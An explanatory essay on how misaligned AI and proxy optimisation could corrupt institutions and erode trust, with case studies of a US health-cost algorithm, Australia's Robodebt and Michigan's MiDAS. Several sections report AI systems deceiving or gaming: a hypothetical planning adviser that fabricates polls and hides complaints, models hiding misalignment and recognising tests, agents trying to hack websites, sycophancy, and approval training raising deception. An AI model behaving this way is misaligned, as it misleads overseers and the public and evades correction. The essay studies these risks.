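# How misaligned AI could corrupt institutional decisions and erode public trust

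## What does it mean for AI to corrupt an institution?

An institution is a lasting body or set of rules, such as an agency, a court or a market, through which people make and enforce collective decisions. Officials, judges, managers and traders increasingly act on the output of artificial intelligence (AI) systems, such as a score that ranks tax returns for audit, a draft ruling or a recommended price. Many of these systems are hard to inspect and correct. They could pull an institution away from its purpose without anyone choosing that result. The public might then stop trusting the institution, or keep trusting it when it no longer deserves trust.

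Legal scholars use the word "corruption" for more than bribery. Lawrence Lessig (2013), in *Institutional Corruption Defined*, applies it to a regular and deliberately used influence, often legal, that turns an institution from its purpose or makes it worse at achieving that purpose. He compares it to a magnet that pulls the needle of a working compass away from north. The influence need not involve money. *Theories of Institutional Corruption* describes a family of views in which the official's gain need not be private and "abuse" means a practice that undermines an institution's basic functions or values.

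Lessig's definition of corruption fits AI imperfectly. It requires a "strategic" influence, meaning one that somebody uses to divert an institution from its purpose, but faulty software may divert an institution without anybody using it to do so. An AI system that diverts an agency by accident therefore does not corrupt it in Lessig's sense. A looser definition that suits AI still requires an influence that diverts the institution, but does not require that anyone intend it.

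### The institution as a loop

To identify where AI corrupts an institution, we first need a model of how an institution works when it works well. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a March 2026 working draft by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, borrows one from 1960s political science, which treats an institution as a system that handles information in three stages. During input, people send in demands and facts through votes, petitions, lawsuits and forms. During processing, officials weigh these and decide. During feedback, the institution announces its decisions, with reasons that people can understand, dispute and use the next time they take part.

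In a disability benefits agency, for example, claimants send forms and medical letters, caseworkers check them against the rules, and the agency sends a decision letter. A claimant who thinks the letter is wrong can point to the sentence she disputes. Her appeal gives the agency new input, and if many appeals succeed on the same point, the agency finds out that it has been misreading a rule.

AI can weaken this loop at any stage. For example, caseworkers may treat a careful, detailed letter as a rough sign of a serious appeal. That sign becomes useless once claimants can have a language model (an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce and analyse language) write such a letter in seconds, even if every letter is honest. The effort of writing an appeal also used to keep the number of appeals within what staff could read. AI makes it much easier to overwhelm an office, though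 activists did so without AI after the 2020 US election. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues recount that Maricopa County received so many records requests that it had to move staff away from running elections.

If the agency uses software to sort the flood of claims, sorting errors determine who gets a hearing. If a model also writes the decision letters, the reasons it gives may not be what led to the refusal. The claimant then appeals against the wrong reasons, and the agency never learns about the real fault.

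The draft acknowledges that the three stages are a simplification, since institutional work often involves several at once, and that participation has long favoured organised and well-resourced groups. The fair comparison for an AI-assisted agency is therefore the human agency that preceded it, including its backlog and bad decisions.

### Misalignment, opacity and steerability

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues something other than what its designers, its users or the institution it serves intend. Here, a system "pursues" a result if its behaviour reliably tends towards it, whether or not the system has an inner wish for it. These parties can disagree. For example, a software company may build a system for speed while the law requires the agency using it to make correct payments. A system that does exactly what the company intended is then misaligned with the agency.

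Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) define misalignment more narrowly in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper. They limit it to cases where a system "knowingly" causes harm against its developer's intent. But they use "knowingly" broadly, to cover any harmful output whose cause an investigator could in principle find in the system or its training. The definition excludes harm caused by something in the outside world that the system had no information about.

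Opacity means that the people affected by a system's output, or responsible for it, cannot learn why the system produced it. The causes are both technical and institutional. A model can print a chain of reasoning for refusing a claim, but Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues point to growing evidence that such text may not match the computation behind the decision, and no one can yet cross-examine a model reliably. Trade secrets and contract terms can also keep auditors away from a model even when they have tools to examine it. Scale makes both problems worse, because a caseworker handles hundreds of decisions and a system can process millions. Human officials are opaque too. A caseworker may act on a hunch and write nothing down, but a court can summon her and she has a reputation to lose.

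Steerability is the degree to which those responsible for a system can reliably change what it does. The nearest idea in the research literature is control, but *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) finds that earlier discussions of how people might lose control of AI do not define control. It adds that people can lose control in many ways without misalignment. An agency usually steers a model by giving it standing instructions, training it further on the agency's own cases, or changing its settings. Where an agency lacks the staff or the legal mandate to do these things, the model runs on the developer's defaults.

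These properties don't always occur together. An agency might know exactly why its software refuses a group of claimants but be unable to change it until the contract ends. Another might be free to retrain its system every week but have no idea what is wrong with it. Misalignment is mostly a nuisance when officials can both understand and change the system, but it is serious when they can do neither.

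### Where misalignment comes from, and what it is not

Misalignment can start with a badly chosen goal. Developers train a system on a measurable proxy for what they want, and the system gets good at the proxy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) cites an experiment in which feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing the evaluators that answers were correct, without making the answers correct more often. In the benefits agency, a system rewarded for closing files may learn to refuse doubtful claims because that closes them fastest.

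A system can also learn the wrong goal from a sound measure. In another experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an AI agent (a system that takes actions over many steps with limited supervision) to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The benefits system could fail in the same way. If nearly every valid claim in the agency's old files came with a hospital letter, the system might learn to look for a hospital letter. It would do well until family doctors started writing the letters instead. Testing under new conditions would expose this fault, but it might not expose a badly chosen goal, because the system would keep scoring well on a flawed measure.

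A hidden objective is a goal that shapes a system's behaviour without the knowledge of those who rely on it. Shah and colleagues imagine an AI planning adviser whose long-term goal is to build a city to one uniform layout. It fabricates polls to show public support and hides complaints. They call the extreme form of this deceptive alignment. On their account, it grows out of the two faults just described once a system can also plan, so a hidden objective need not have a separate origin. Concealment makes it worse, because a system that behaves well whenever somebody is checking can pass either sort of test.

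In April 2025, Shah and colleagues reported that they had seen AI systems learn wrong goals but had not yet seen this produce long-term goals. By November 2026, *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) was describing models as increasingly good at strategically hiding misalignment and recognising tests, and it reported that misaligned agents had tried to hack government websites and outside companies. Those attempts are evidence that agents acted against their operators' intentions, but they do not by themselves establish that any agent held a lasting secret goal.

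Ordinary error is different from all of this. Shah and colleagues note that medical staff often pass on key information by word of mouth, so a system with access only to the digital record may make bad decisions. Giving the system the missing fact fixes the problem. Misuse is also different, because a person deliberately directs the system to do harm, as when an official has the benefits software flag supporters of the opposition. Plain bribery, in which a claimant pays a caseworker, need not involve the software.

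The lines between misalignment, misuse and accidents are less clear than these examples suggest. Shah and colleagues count biased scoring of loan applicants as misalignment because the fault sits inside the model, though many people would just call it a mistake. Misuse can also become easier as alignment improves. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. They have far more capable future systems in mind, but the same reasoning applies in an office, because software that follows instructions faithfully will also follow a crooked manager's instructions. An accident can also become corruption in Lessig's full sense if managers discover that their system refuses valid claims and deliberately keep it because the budget looks better.

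### What better alignment would fix

Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that no amount of it would be enough on its own to protect institutions. They set out seven ways AI could damage social and political institutions and sort them by how they relate to alignment.

Three of the seven harms would persist however well developers aligned their models. Agencies could still be overwhelmed by submissions, and plausible content would still cost less to produce than to check. Citizens could also lose leverage as governments and firms came to need their labour less, which is part of what researchers call gradual disempowerment. Cost and scale drive these harms, so inspecting the models one at a time would miss them. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) makes the general point that good behaviour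 by each component does not always produce good behaviour by the whole system.

Another three risks come from alignment methods. Training that makes models safe and helpful also narrows the range of ideas they express. Training for user satisfaction encourages sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Sycophancy can reinforce people's existing beliefs. And a government that buys a model also acquires the developer's written rules for how the model should behave. The remaining risk is authority that nobody can audit, and the limitations of models make it worse. Explanations that matched the model's computation would help, but trade secrets and the number of decisions would still make auditing difficult.

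Harms caused by alignment are not always easy to separate from harms caused by misalignment. Shah and colleagues list sycophancy as a form of misalignment, while the draft presents it as a side effect of alignment methods. Both descriptions are right, because a method meant to align the system gave it a badly chosen goal, the user's approval. Better methods could reduce this harm, as the draft partly acknowledges. But when a harm comes from the developer's built-in rules, the model may be behaving exactly as designed, and better training cannot settle whose values a public agency ought to apply.

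The draft also addresses the view that societies will adapt to AI as they did to the printing press. It argues that they may have only years to make an adjustment that once took decades, and that AI may weaken the institutions that would have to adjust. These concerns are reasonable, but they are forecasts.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is what people believe about an institution, while trustworthiness is whether the institution deserves that belief. Lessig includes both in his definition of corruption because some institutions cannot function without public confidence. A public health body, for example, achieves little if nobody follows its advice. But he also gives the example of the *Washington Post*, whose reporting undermined public trust in the Nixon presidency, a loss of trust that few people regret.

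A fall in trust can do harm or good. If a benefits agency decides claims accurately, but rumours about its software scare off people who qualify, the loss of trust does harm. If the software is refusing valid claims, distrust leads people to appeal, and their appeals may expose the fault. Claimants are probably worst off when they trust a system that is failing them. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) argues that people can have good reason to distrust even a system that fulfils its technical purpose, with algorithmic discrimination as the leading example.

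Trust is also easy to mismeasure. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) distinguishes it from observed reliance on a system. At the benefits agency, for example, a claimant with no other income will use the online portal whether or not she trusts it. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) argues that when an algorithm loses legitimacy, the institution that delegated decisions to it can lose legitimacy too. Officials then have to acknowledge the error and ask for another chance, because the algorithm can't.

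### Four kinds of evidence

Theory describes what would follow if certain assumptions held. The planning adviser that fabricates polls is a theoretical example. It shows how a harm could come about and what would have to be true first, but adding more such scenarios would not show how likely the harm is.

Laboratory tests can isolate causes because researchers can change one condition while keeping the rest constant. *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (2026) placed AI agents in simulated governments and found that the structure of authority affected integrity failures more than the choice of model did, except among models whose results had already saturated. A real ministry may not behave like the simulation. Bengio and colleagues note a further problem specific to AI, which is that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so good behaviour in a test may not continue in deployment.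 Evidence of AI's benefits also has limits. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026), which favours using AI to help citizens deliberate, acknowledges that its evidence comes from carefully designed settings and does not yet show reliable performance across deployments.

Field incidents are documented events from real use. A single incident proves that something can happen outside the laboratory, and may reveal a way for it to happen that no tester had thought of, but it doesn't show how often it happens. Bengio and colleagues note that investigators have documented many cases of AI-generated fraud and blackmail, but systematic data on prevalence and severity remain limited. Incidents are also recorded only if someone notices them. A system crash makes the news, but a system that makes every tenth decision slightly worse may never appear in any database.

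Measured institutional effects come from comparing outcomes such as wrongful refusals, successful appeals, prices and levels of trust with and without AI. This is the most direct evidence of harm to an institution, if the comparison is fair and measures the outcome that matters. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cite a large randomised experiment on Twitter, which found that personalised ranking amplified political content, unevenly across the political spectrum. The experiment measured a deployed system's effect on what people saw. Whether this changed their politics would need to be measured separately.

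Such measurements take time, and AI systems change quickly, so policymakers face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". They may entrench measures that do not work if they act early, or leave the public exposed if they wait for conclusive data.

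## How can AI that follows its instructions defeat an institution's purpose?

If an agency asks its benefits software to close files faster, the software can follow that instruction by refusing doubtful claims. Most institutions rely on proxies like the number of closed files because need, justice and safety are hard to measure directly. A proxy can work well for years and then fail when a capable system starts optimising for it.

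The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate several mechanisms behind it. Suppose the benefits agency treats a thick medical file as a sign of severe disability:

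- **Regressional:** thickness tracks severity imperfectly, so some of the thickest files belong to people with wordy doctors.
- **Extremal:** the link holds for ordinary files but breaks down for a 900-page one, which may be thick because of an old lawsuit.
- **Causal:** telling doctors to write more makes files thicker without changing anyone's health.
- **Adversarial:** claimants learn the rule and pad their files.

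*Embedded Agency* (2019) treats the regressional mechanism as the easiest to overcome. The extremal mechanism is harder to anticipate because the change comes suddenly as a system grows more powerful.

### Why optimising harder widens the gap

A small model shows how the regressional mechanism works. Let V be the true value of a case to the institution, E the error in the measurement, and P = V + E the score that officials see. Assume that V and E are independent normal variables with mean zero. Choosing cases with high scores then means choosing partly for high value and partly for lucky errors. Among cases with a score of p,

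expected V = p × var(V) / (var(V) + var(E)).

The fraction is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences in value. It also equals the covariance of V and P divided by the variance of P, because the error is independent of V and so the covariance equals var(V).

If var(V) is 1, a case that scores 4 has an expected true value of 4 × 1/2 = 2 when var(E) is 1, but only 4 × 1/5 = 0.8 when var(E) is 4. About one case in 27 scores 4 or more on the noisier measure, compared with one in 430 on the better one. An agency using the noisier measure would therefore see more apparent successes, but they would be worth less on average.

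The more selective the agency is, the more the scores of its chosen cases overstate their true value. With equal variances, a score of 1 overstates the true value by 0.5 and a score of 4 overstates it by 2. In this model the true value still rises with the score, so stricter selection yields better cases, even though they fall further short of their scores. An agency that knows the variances can correct the overstatement by shrinking each score by the right fraction, but this adds no information about which cases are best.

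This changes when the error has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than a normal curve implies. Suppose the agency ranks claims by the medical costs on file, and a typist has added a zero to the costs in one file in a thousand. The mistakes hardly matter among the top tenth of claims, but they may account for most of the top handful. If the error has a heavy tail and the true value does not, the expected true value rises with the score at first, then falls back towards the average.

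In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the outcome depends critically on this tail. They distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it harms that goal. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) also describes a benign case, where the true value has the heavier tail and further optimisation keeps helping. Real errors are seldom independent of the thing measured, so Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop the assumption of independence in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. They find that dependence does not change the nature of the effect when both tails are light, but they construct a heavy-tailed example in which over-optimisation occurs.

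The power of the optimiser therefore matters. A manager who compares five ways of running an office will probably not find the one where the measure is most misleading, but software that compares a million ways might. The agency will rarely know beforehand how heavy the tail is, because its records contain few extreme cases.

A proxy can also leave things out. The philosophy paper *Against proxy* models a proxy that responds to only some of the features that matter, as a step count does when someone uses it to measure health. If staff time is limited, a system that maximises the measured features will take time away from the unmeasured ones.

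### A health algorithm that predicted cost

The best-documented deployed case comes from American health care. Hospitals and insurers run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra nurses and appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals and insurers use commercial software to find the patients who most need the extra care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product. Tools of this kind score roughly 200 million Americans a year, according to industry estimates.

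The software predicted each patient's future health care costs as a proxy for future need. At the hospital in the study, patients with risk scores above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for the programme. Those between the 55th and 97th percentiles were referred to their doctor, who decided whether they would benefit. Obermeyer and colleagues linked the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients from 2013 to 2015 to diagnoses, laboratory results and insurance claims. They then checked whether patients with the same score were equally ill.

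At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. This gap arose because Black patients had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them than on equally sick White patients. Across the whole sample, Black patients cost about 12% more than White patients but had about 58% more active illnesses. They made more emergency visits and fewer outpatient visits. Software trained on the bills accurately predicted what the health system would spend, and so reproduced its past underspending on Black patients.

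To measure the damage, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection. They replaced healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until patients at the threshold were equally sick in both groups. In the simulation, the Black share of patients selected for extra help rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. According to the summary that *Science* printed with their article, changing the algorithm so that it no longer used cost as a proxy eliminated the racial bias in predicting who needs extra care. That result concerns predictions and does not show how much patients' health would improve.

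The simple model above needs one change to fit this case, because the error in the cost measure was systematically lower for one group. Suppose the error averages −1 for that group and zero for everyone else, with both variances equal to 1. A score of 4 then implies an expected true need of 2.5 in the first group and 2 in the second. Applying the same threshold to both groups therefore excludes some people in the first group who have greater need than people admitted from the second.

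The study is an example of a badly chosen target more than of Goodhart's law, because nobody found that the link between cost and need weakened as the software improved. But predicting costs more accurately would not have removed the bias, and a developer who checked only the accuracy of those predictions would have been satisfied.

### Why institutions might drift towards what they can measure

People can fix one hospital programme that uses a bad proxy, but Paul Christiano (2019) argues in *What failure looks like* that AI could push much of society towards pursuing bad proxies. In his example, a campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work, or model Bob's behaviour and search the model for a way to sway him. These methods work for any goal that someone can measure quickly. They work much less well for helping Bob decide whether he ought to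 vote for Alice, because no quick measurement shows whether he has reasoned well.

People already find measurable goals easier to pursue, and machine learning widens the difference because it improves by trial and error against a measure. An institution that adopts it will improve much faster at what it can count than at what it can't. Managers who notice a problem can add another measure, such as a satisfaction survey, but the system will then optimise for that too. Sycophancy in language models trained on user approval is a form of this. In a discussion below the essay, Christiano adds that developers would probably prevent the crude failures, so the remaining ones would look fine on every check people could understand.

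Carl Shulman objects in the same discussion that this halfway state is unstable. He argues that people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to build better-aligned AI and would largely reverse harms such as manipulation by click-maximising social media. If they had lost the power to do so, things would get far worse than in Christiano's first scenario. Christiano's median expectation was that people would solve alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe, and he accepted that the period he described might be short. The two disagree mostly about whether people would still be able to tell that something had gone wrong and act on it. Christiano's essay describes a mechanism but does not measure how far any institution has moved.

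### Accidents without a culprit

There may be nobody to blame for such a failure. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) classifies society-wide harms from AI by accountability: whose actions led to the harm, whether those people formed a unified group, and whether they intended it. The categories include wilful indifference, deliberate use of AI as a weapon by criminals or states, and several kinds of unintended accident, which the paper illustrates with short fictional stories.

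Diffusion of responsibility covers harm from systems that no single group built or controls. In one story, employers use a free algorithm to screen out applicants who seem likely to be arrested. The rejected applicants stay unemployed, and some turn to theft. Police use the same predictions to choose whom to investigate, so they arrest more unemployed people, and the algorithm uses news of those arrests to make its next predictions. Each user has a sensible local reason to trust the algorithm. An audit might even find that its accuracy is improving, since its predictions help cause the arrests they forecast.

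The "flash crash" of 2010 is a real precedent. Trading algorithms from many firms interacted and briefly cut the value of US shares by more than $1 trillion. Critch and Russell also imagine automated companies that trade mainly with one another until people can no longer redirect them. This scenario is an early version of the worry about gradual disempowerment.

A single well-meaning developer can also cause more harm than expected when a product that works in a trial spreads much further. Critch and Russell describe an advice chatbot that does well in a six-month test on separate individuals, which could not show how its advice would affect groups. In the test, it advises people to get some distance from sources of stress. After its release, it gives the same advice to whole groups of friends. They take it more seriously because everyone around them has heard it too, and many leave their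 jobs or colleges together.

AI can also cause more harm than expected. In a hypothetical example from Critch and Russell, governments adopt software to help them negotiate treaties, and its developer trains it to increase engagement as a proxy for good performance. The software settles the small disputes that officials face each day, but the agreements it drafts grow so complex that governments cannot manage them without it. Trade slowly declines and wars become more frequent. Critch and Russell call this pattern "racketeering", in which a system creates problems that make its users depend on it.

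A critic could fairly call this last case negligence, because a developer who trains on engagement in 2026 has had plenty of warning that it is a bad proxy for benefit. The accident category fits best when the harm depends on how several organisations' systems interact, because no developer could have found the harm by testing its own product.

### What happens when models compete for approval

Competition gives organisations a reason to keep a proxy even after they recognise that it is bad. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what training for competitive success does to a language model. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. A model wrote two versions for each item, and twenty simulated people, all played by another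 language model, commented on the versions and picked a favourite.

El and Zou then trained each model on the versions that won the majority. In a second method, called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. Finally, they tested the trained models against the originals on new items and used another language model to flag harmful content. They instructed the models throughout to stay truthful.

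The table gives El and Zou's results for text feedback. "Gain" is the trained model's win rate against the original, in percentage points above 50%. The other columns give the share of outputs flagged before and after training.

| Task | Flagged content | Qwen gain | Qwen flagged | Llama gain | Llama flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Misrepresentation | +0.5 | 0.9% → 1.3% | +5.9 | 2.3% → 2.6% |
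| Elections | Disinformation | +3.0 | 5.7% → 7.2% | +4.9 | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Elections | Populist rhetoric | +3.0 | 26.7% → 29.9% | +4.9 | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Social media | Disinformation | +7.5 | 1.7% → 4.8% | +2.4 | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Social media | Encouraging unsafe behaviour | +7.5 | 1.6% → 1.9% | +2.4 | 1.0% → 1.4% |

Flagged content rose in nine of the ten comparisons. The exception was Llama's disinformation on social media, which fell by 28.9%. Some of the increases are large in relative terms but small in absolute terms. Qwen's social media disinformation rose by 188.6%, or about 31 extra posts per thousand. Llama's misrepresentation in sales rose by 14.0%, or about three extra pitches per thousand.

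El and Zou's abstract makes the trade-off look clearer than it was. The 6.3% gain in sales and the 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing that it reports together come from different training methods. Its election figures combine Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation and populism. The social media figures do come from the same model and training method.

The simulated audience is a larger limitation. El and Zou repeated the experiment with audience members described by age, education, income and the like instead of short biographies. On average, populism still rose by 19.3% and misrepresentation by 18.0%, while election disinformation did not change and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell by 5.7%. They also showed real people pairs of product descriptions, and people chose the trained Llama's version 520 times out of 925 (56.2%), so the gain in appeal carried over to humans,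 at least for sales. This test did not examine whether people would reward deception, and El and Zou acknowledge that real users can draw on outside knowledge and punish invented claims.

The experiment also involves less competition than its title suggests. Each model was trained on the better of its own two attempts, and no rival adapted in response. The results support the claim that training on audience approval can make a model less honest even when it is instructed to be honest. The claim that markets would drive every firm into a race to the bottom is still a prediction.

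### Have institutions not always done this?

Police forces, schools and hospitals pursued targets long before they had AI. Many targets improved services, and when one failed badly, somebody usually noticed and changed it. Similarly, YouTube's recommendation system first maximised clicks, and the company later changed it to take account of viewers' feedback. The fault in the health algorithm also proved fixable once researchers had found it. These cases are good reason to doubt that a bad proxy must end in disaster, but each correction depended on somebody noticing the harm in time and having the power to change the target.

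AI systems can change too quickly for appeals to correct them in time. If an agency retrains its software every week and an appeal takes eight months, it will retrain the software about 35 times before the first appeal succeeds. Human offices drift too, but a caseworker changes her habits more slowly and may object to a rule that seems to be hurting people. Slow correction can do harm even when the system never changes, as in Australia's Robodebt scheme for recovering welfare debts, which ran for years before the government abandoned it.

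The effect of scale is more mixed. A hundred offices using the same software make the same mistakes, whereas the mistakes of a hundred caseworkers vary and partly cancel out. But a shared system leaves consistent records of what it did, and one change can correct it everywhere. Obermeyer and colleagues could detect the bias because one algorithm had scored tens of thousands of patients in the same way, and a similar study of a thousand doctors' private judgments would have been much harder.

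Opacity weakens the historical comparison more. Obermeyer and colleagues could see the algorithm's inputs, its outputs and what later happened to patients, information that trade secrecy usually keeps from outside researchers. Critch and Russell describe the opposite situation in a story about a company whose automated testing has learned to win users by creating problems for them. An outside auditor cannot understand the system and finds no fault, so the company continues as before.

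Critch and Russell also compare algorithms with food. Diners cannot taste a trace of lead, and the harm builds up slowly, but regulators can protect them because laboratories can test for lead. The health researchers could similarly use blood tests and diagnoses to measure illness independently of cost. Many institutions have no such test. A court cannot measure whether a sentence was just, and a benefits agency may know about its mistakes only from the people who appeal. If the agency's software also writes letters that discourage appeals, fewer people will appeal, and managers may take the drop as proof that the agency's decisions have improved.

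## What went wrong when governments automated decisions about citizens?

Benefits agencies in Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands have used software to look for people who had received money they were not entitled to. All three wrongly pursued thousands of people and took years to correct their mistakes. Australia's Robodebt scheme has the fullest public record because the government set up a public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), under Catherine Holmes.

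### How Robodebt created debts

Under Australian law, a person's benefit depends on what they earn in each fortnight, so someone with plenty of work in March and none in June gets help in June. The Department of Human Services wanted to check past payments against income figures from the tax office. But employers only had to report the total they had paid over a period, which could be the whole financial year. The department's software divided that total evenly among the fortnights in the period. If the average exceeded what a recipient could earn before losing benefit, the department assumed it had overpaid them and raised a debt. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), a post on the law blog barnoldlaw, reproduces the overview of Holmes's report, which describes the method.

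Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and spends the next 13 on benefits, earning nothing. She declares everything correctly and owes nothing. Her employer reports A$26,000 for the year, and the software spreads it evenly over 26 fortnights. It therefore attributes A$1,000 of earnings to each fortnight she was on benefits.

The size of the false debt depends on how quickly benefits fall as income rises. Under a simplified rule in which a recipient loses 50 cents of benefit for every dollar earned above A$200 a fortnight, the software would calculate an overpayment of 0.5 × (1,000 − 200) = A$400 for each benefit fortnight, or A$5,200 in total. The department also added a 10% penalty, which would bring the bill to A$5,720. If the employer had given the exact dates of her job, the software would have put all the income in the right fortnights and found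 no debt.

Averaging can also miss real overpayments. Under the same simplified rule, someone who receives benefits all year but hides earnings of A$400 a fortnight for six months is overpaid A$1,300. Their income averages only A$200 a fortnight over the year, so the software detects no overpayment.

The method works when people earn the same amount every fortnight. An article in Austaxpolicy, whose author wrote an expert report for the commission, notes that this is unlikely for many people who don't work standard full-time hours, especially students, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide. Officials seldom used averaging before Robodebt, and when they did, they usually had the recipient's agreement and other evidence that the income was steady.

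The department had evidence of the problem before the scheme started. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), a departmental analysis in 2014 found that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the manually calculated amount. The method therefore almost never gave the right answer, although some of the differences may have been small, so the figure does not mean that 95% of people owed nothing.

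### Who had to prove what

Before Robodebt, a mismatch between tax and benefit records was a reason to investigate. Compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. They contacted the recipient and, if that did not settle the matter, asked employers for more precise information. Under Robodebt, the department treated the tax figures as correct unless the recipient could show otherwise. It planned to examine 866,857 mismatches from three financial years. After the full launch in September 2016, it sent 20,000 letters a week, about the number of files officers had previously reviewed in a year.

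Recipients had to explain what they had earned up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Some of their employers had gone out of business. Staff left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters to push people towards the online system, and the debt notices did not explain how the debt was calculated.

People who did not respond got an averaged debt by default. In the 2015 pilots only about 40% of recipients had made contact, so the department could expect most people not to respond. Many of those who did not respond had moved house or stopped checking their online accounts. Others logged on and confirmed that the annual figure was right, as the letter asked, but were not warned that the department would then average it. By late January 2017 the department had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, 76%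 of those subject to the online system.

### Five years of warnings

Lawyers in a second department, Social Services, raised doubts before the scheme existed. The table follows the account in barnoldlaw.

| When | Warning | What officials did |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Government lawyers advised that averaging might be inconsistent with the law | Sent Cabinet a proposal in 2015 that did not mention averaging and falsely claimed that income assessment would not change |
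| December 2016 to January 2017 | News reports and a national welfare body described false debts | Defended the scheme and attacked critics in the media |
| Early 2017 | The Commonwealth Ombudsman, an official watchdog, asked about the scheme's legality | Gave an untrue explanation of the 2014 advice, after which the Ombudsman left the question out of his report |
| During the scheme | Tribunal members cancelled debts because averaging could not prove them | Corrected those cases and kept averaging |
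| August 2018 | An outside law firm's draft advice rejected averaging | Never had the draft put into final form or acted on it |
| March 2019 | Government solicitors advised that averaging could not prove the debt in a court case | Recalculated that person's debt as zero in the hope of ending the case, and sought further advice |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advised that averaged income alone could not prove a debt | Settled a second court case and stopped relying on averaging alone in November |

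The scheme ended nearly five years after the first legal advice. Holmes concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised it at the beginning of 2017, when it had become apparent that the scheme was unfair and probably illegal.

The tribunal correctly identified the fault, and the department should have changed the rule in response to its decisions. Instead, the department used them to settle individual complaints and otherwise ignored them. They were easier to ignore because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. The Ombudsman's 2017 report helped Robodebt survive, since ministers cited it as proof that the scheme was lawful.

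### What Robodebt cost

In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), Justice Beach of the Federal Court of Australia put the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion or more, raised against about 433,000 people. The government had recovered about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them, an average of nearly A$2,000 each. In 2020 the government announced that it would refund these payments and cancel the unpaid debts. Holmes puts the refunds at A$746 million.

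Compensation for the harm itself came separately. A class action settled for about A$112 million in 2021. The royal commission then uncovered thousands of documents supporting allegations that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. Those allegations led to a new settlement, and in June 2026 Beach approved up to A$475 million in further compensation. Because the parties settled, no trial tested what individual officials had known.

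The harm was not only financial. Beach referred to many documented cases of people whose deaths were connected to a Robodebt, and the new settlement covers those close to them who developed a psychiatric illness as a result. Beach expected the last individually assessed claims to be paid by the end of July 2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended.

### Fraud findings in Michigan

While Robodebt's letters demanded money, Michigan's unemployment agency used software to accuse people of fraud, which implies intent to deceive. Its Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) decided whether people qualified for benefits and whether recipients had committed fraud. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reported that the agency had fined innocent people tens of thousands of dollars.

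The agency later reviewed the fraud cases from October 2013 to August 2015, which involved 49,910 people, and published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, 2017). Reviewers reversed 85% of the fraud findings in the 40,195 cases that the computer program had resolved by itself, and 44% in the 22,589 cases that the program had started and then passed to an investigator. In total, they reversed about 44,000 of 62,784 findings, or 70%.

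The lower reversal rate suggests that investigators helped, although the agency may have sent them a different kind of case. Still, nearly half of the findings that a person had handled were wrong. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, is one possible reason, but poor evidence or bad instructions could also explain the errors.

The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not tried to defraud anyone. The 85% is therefore the error rate for accusations of fraud, and the share of people who owed nothing was smaller. In other cases, the agency made a mistake like the one in the Robodebt example. It relied on quarterly wages and later discovered that the person had not earned them in the weeks when they claimed benefits.

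A fraud finding stood unless the claimant appealed, and appeals often brought out facts the agency had lacked. Appeals had resolved only 4,955 cases from the period, while another 62,784 were never appealed. A manager who looked only at appeals would have seen about 7% of the cases and missed tens of thousands of bad findings.

The agency promised in autumn 2015 that employees would double-check the system's findings. In April 2016, FOX 17 reported that a state audit had found the agency still needed to explain its accusations better. By the time the agency finished the review in August 2017, almost four years after the first of these cases, it was refunding more than US$20.8 million. The agency was reviewing its own work, but it had little reason to exaggerate how many people it had wrongly accused.

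### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

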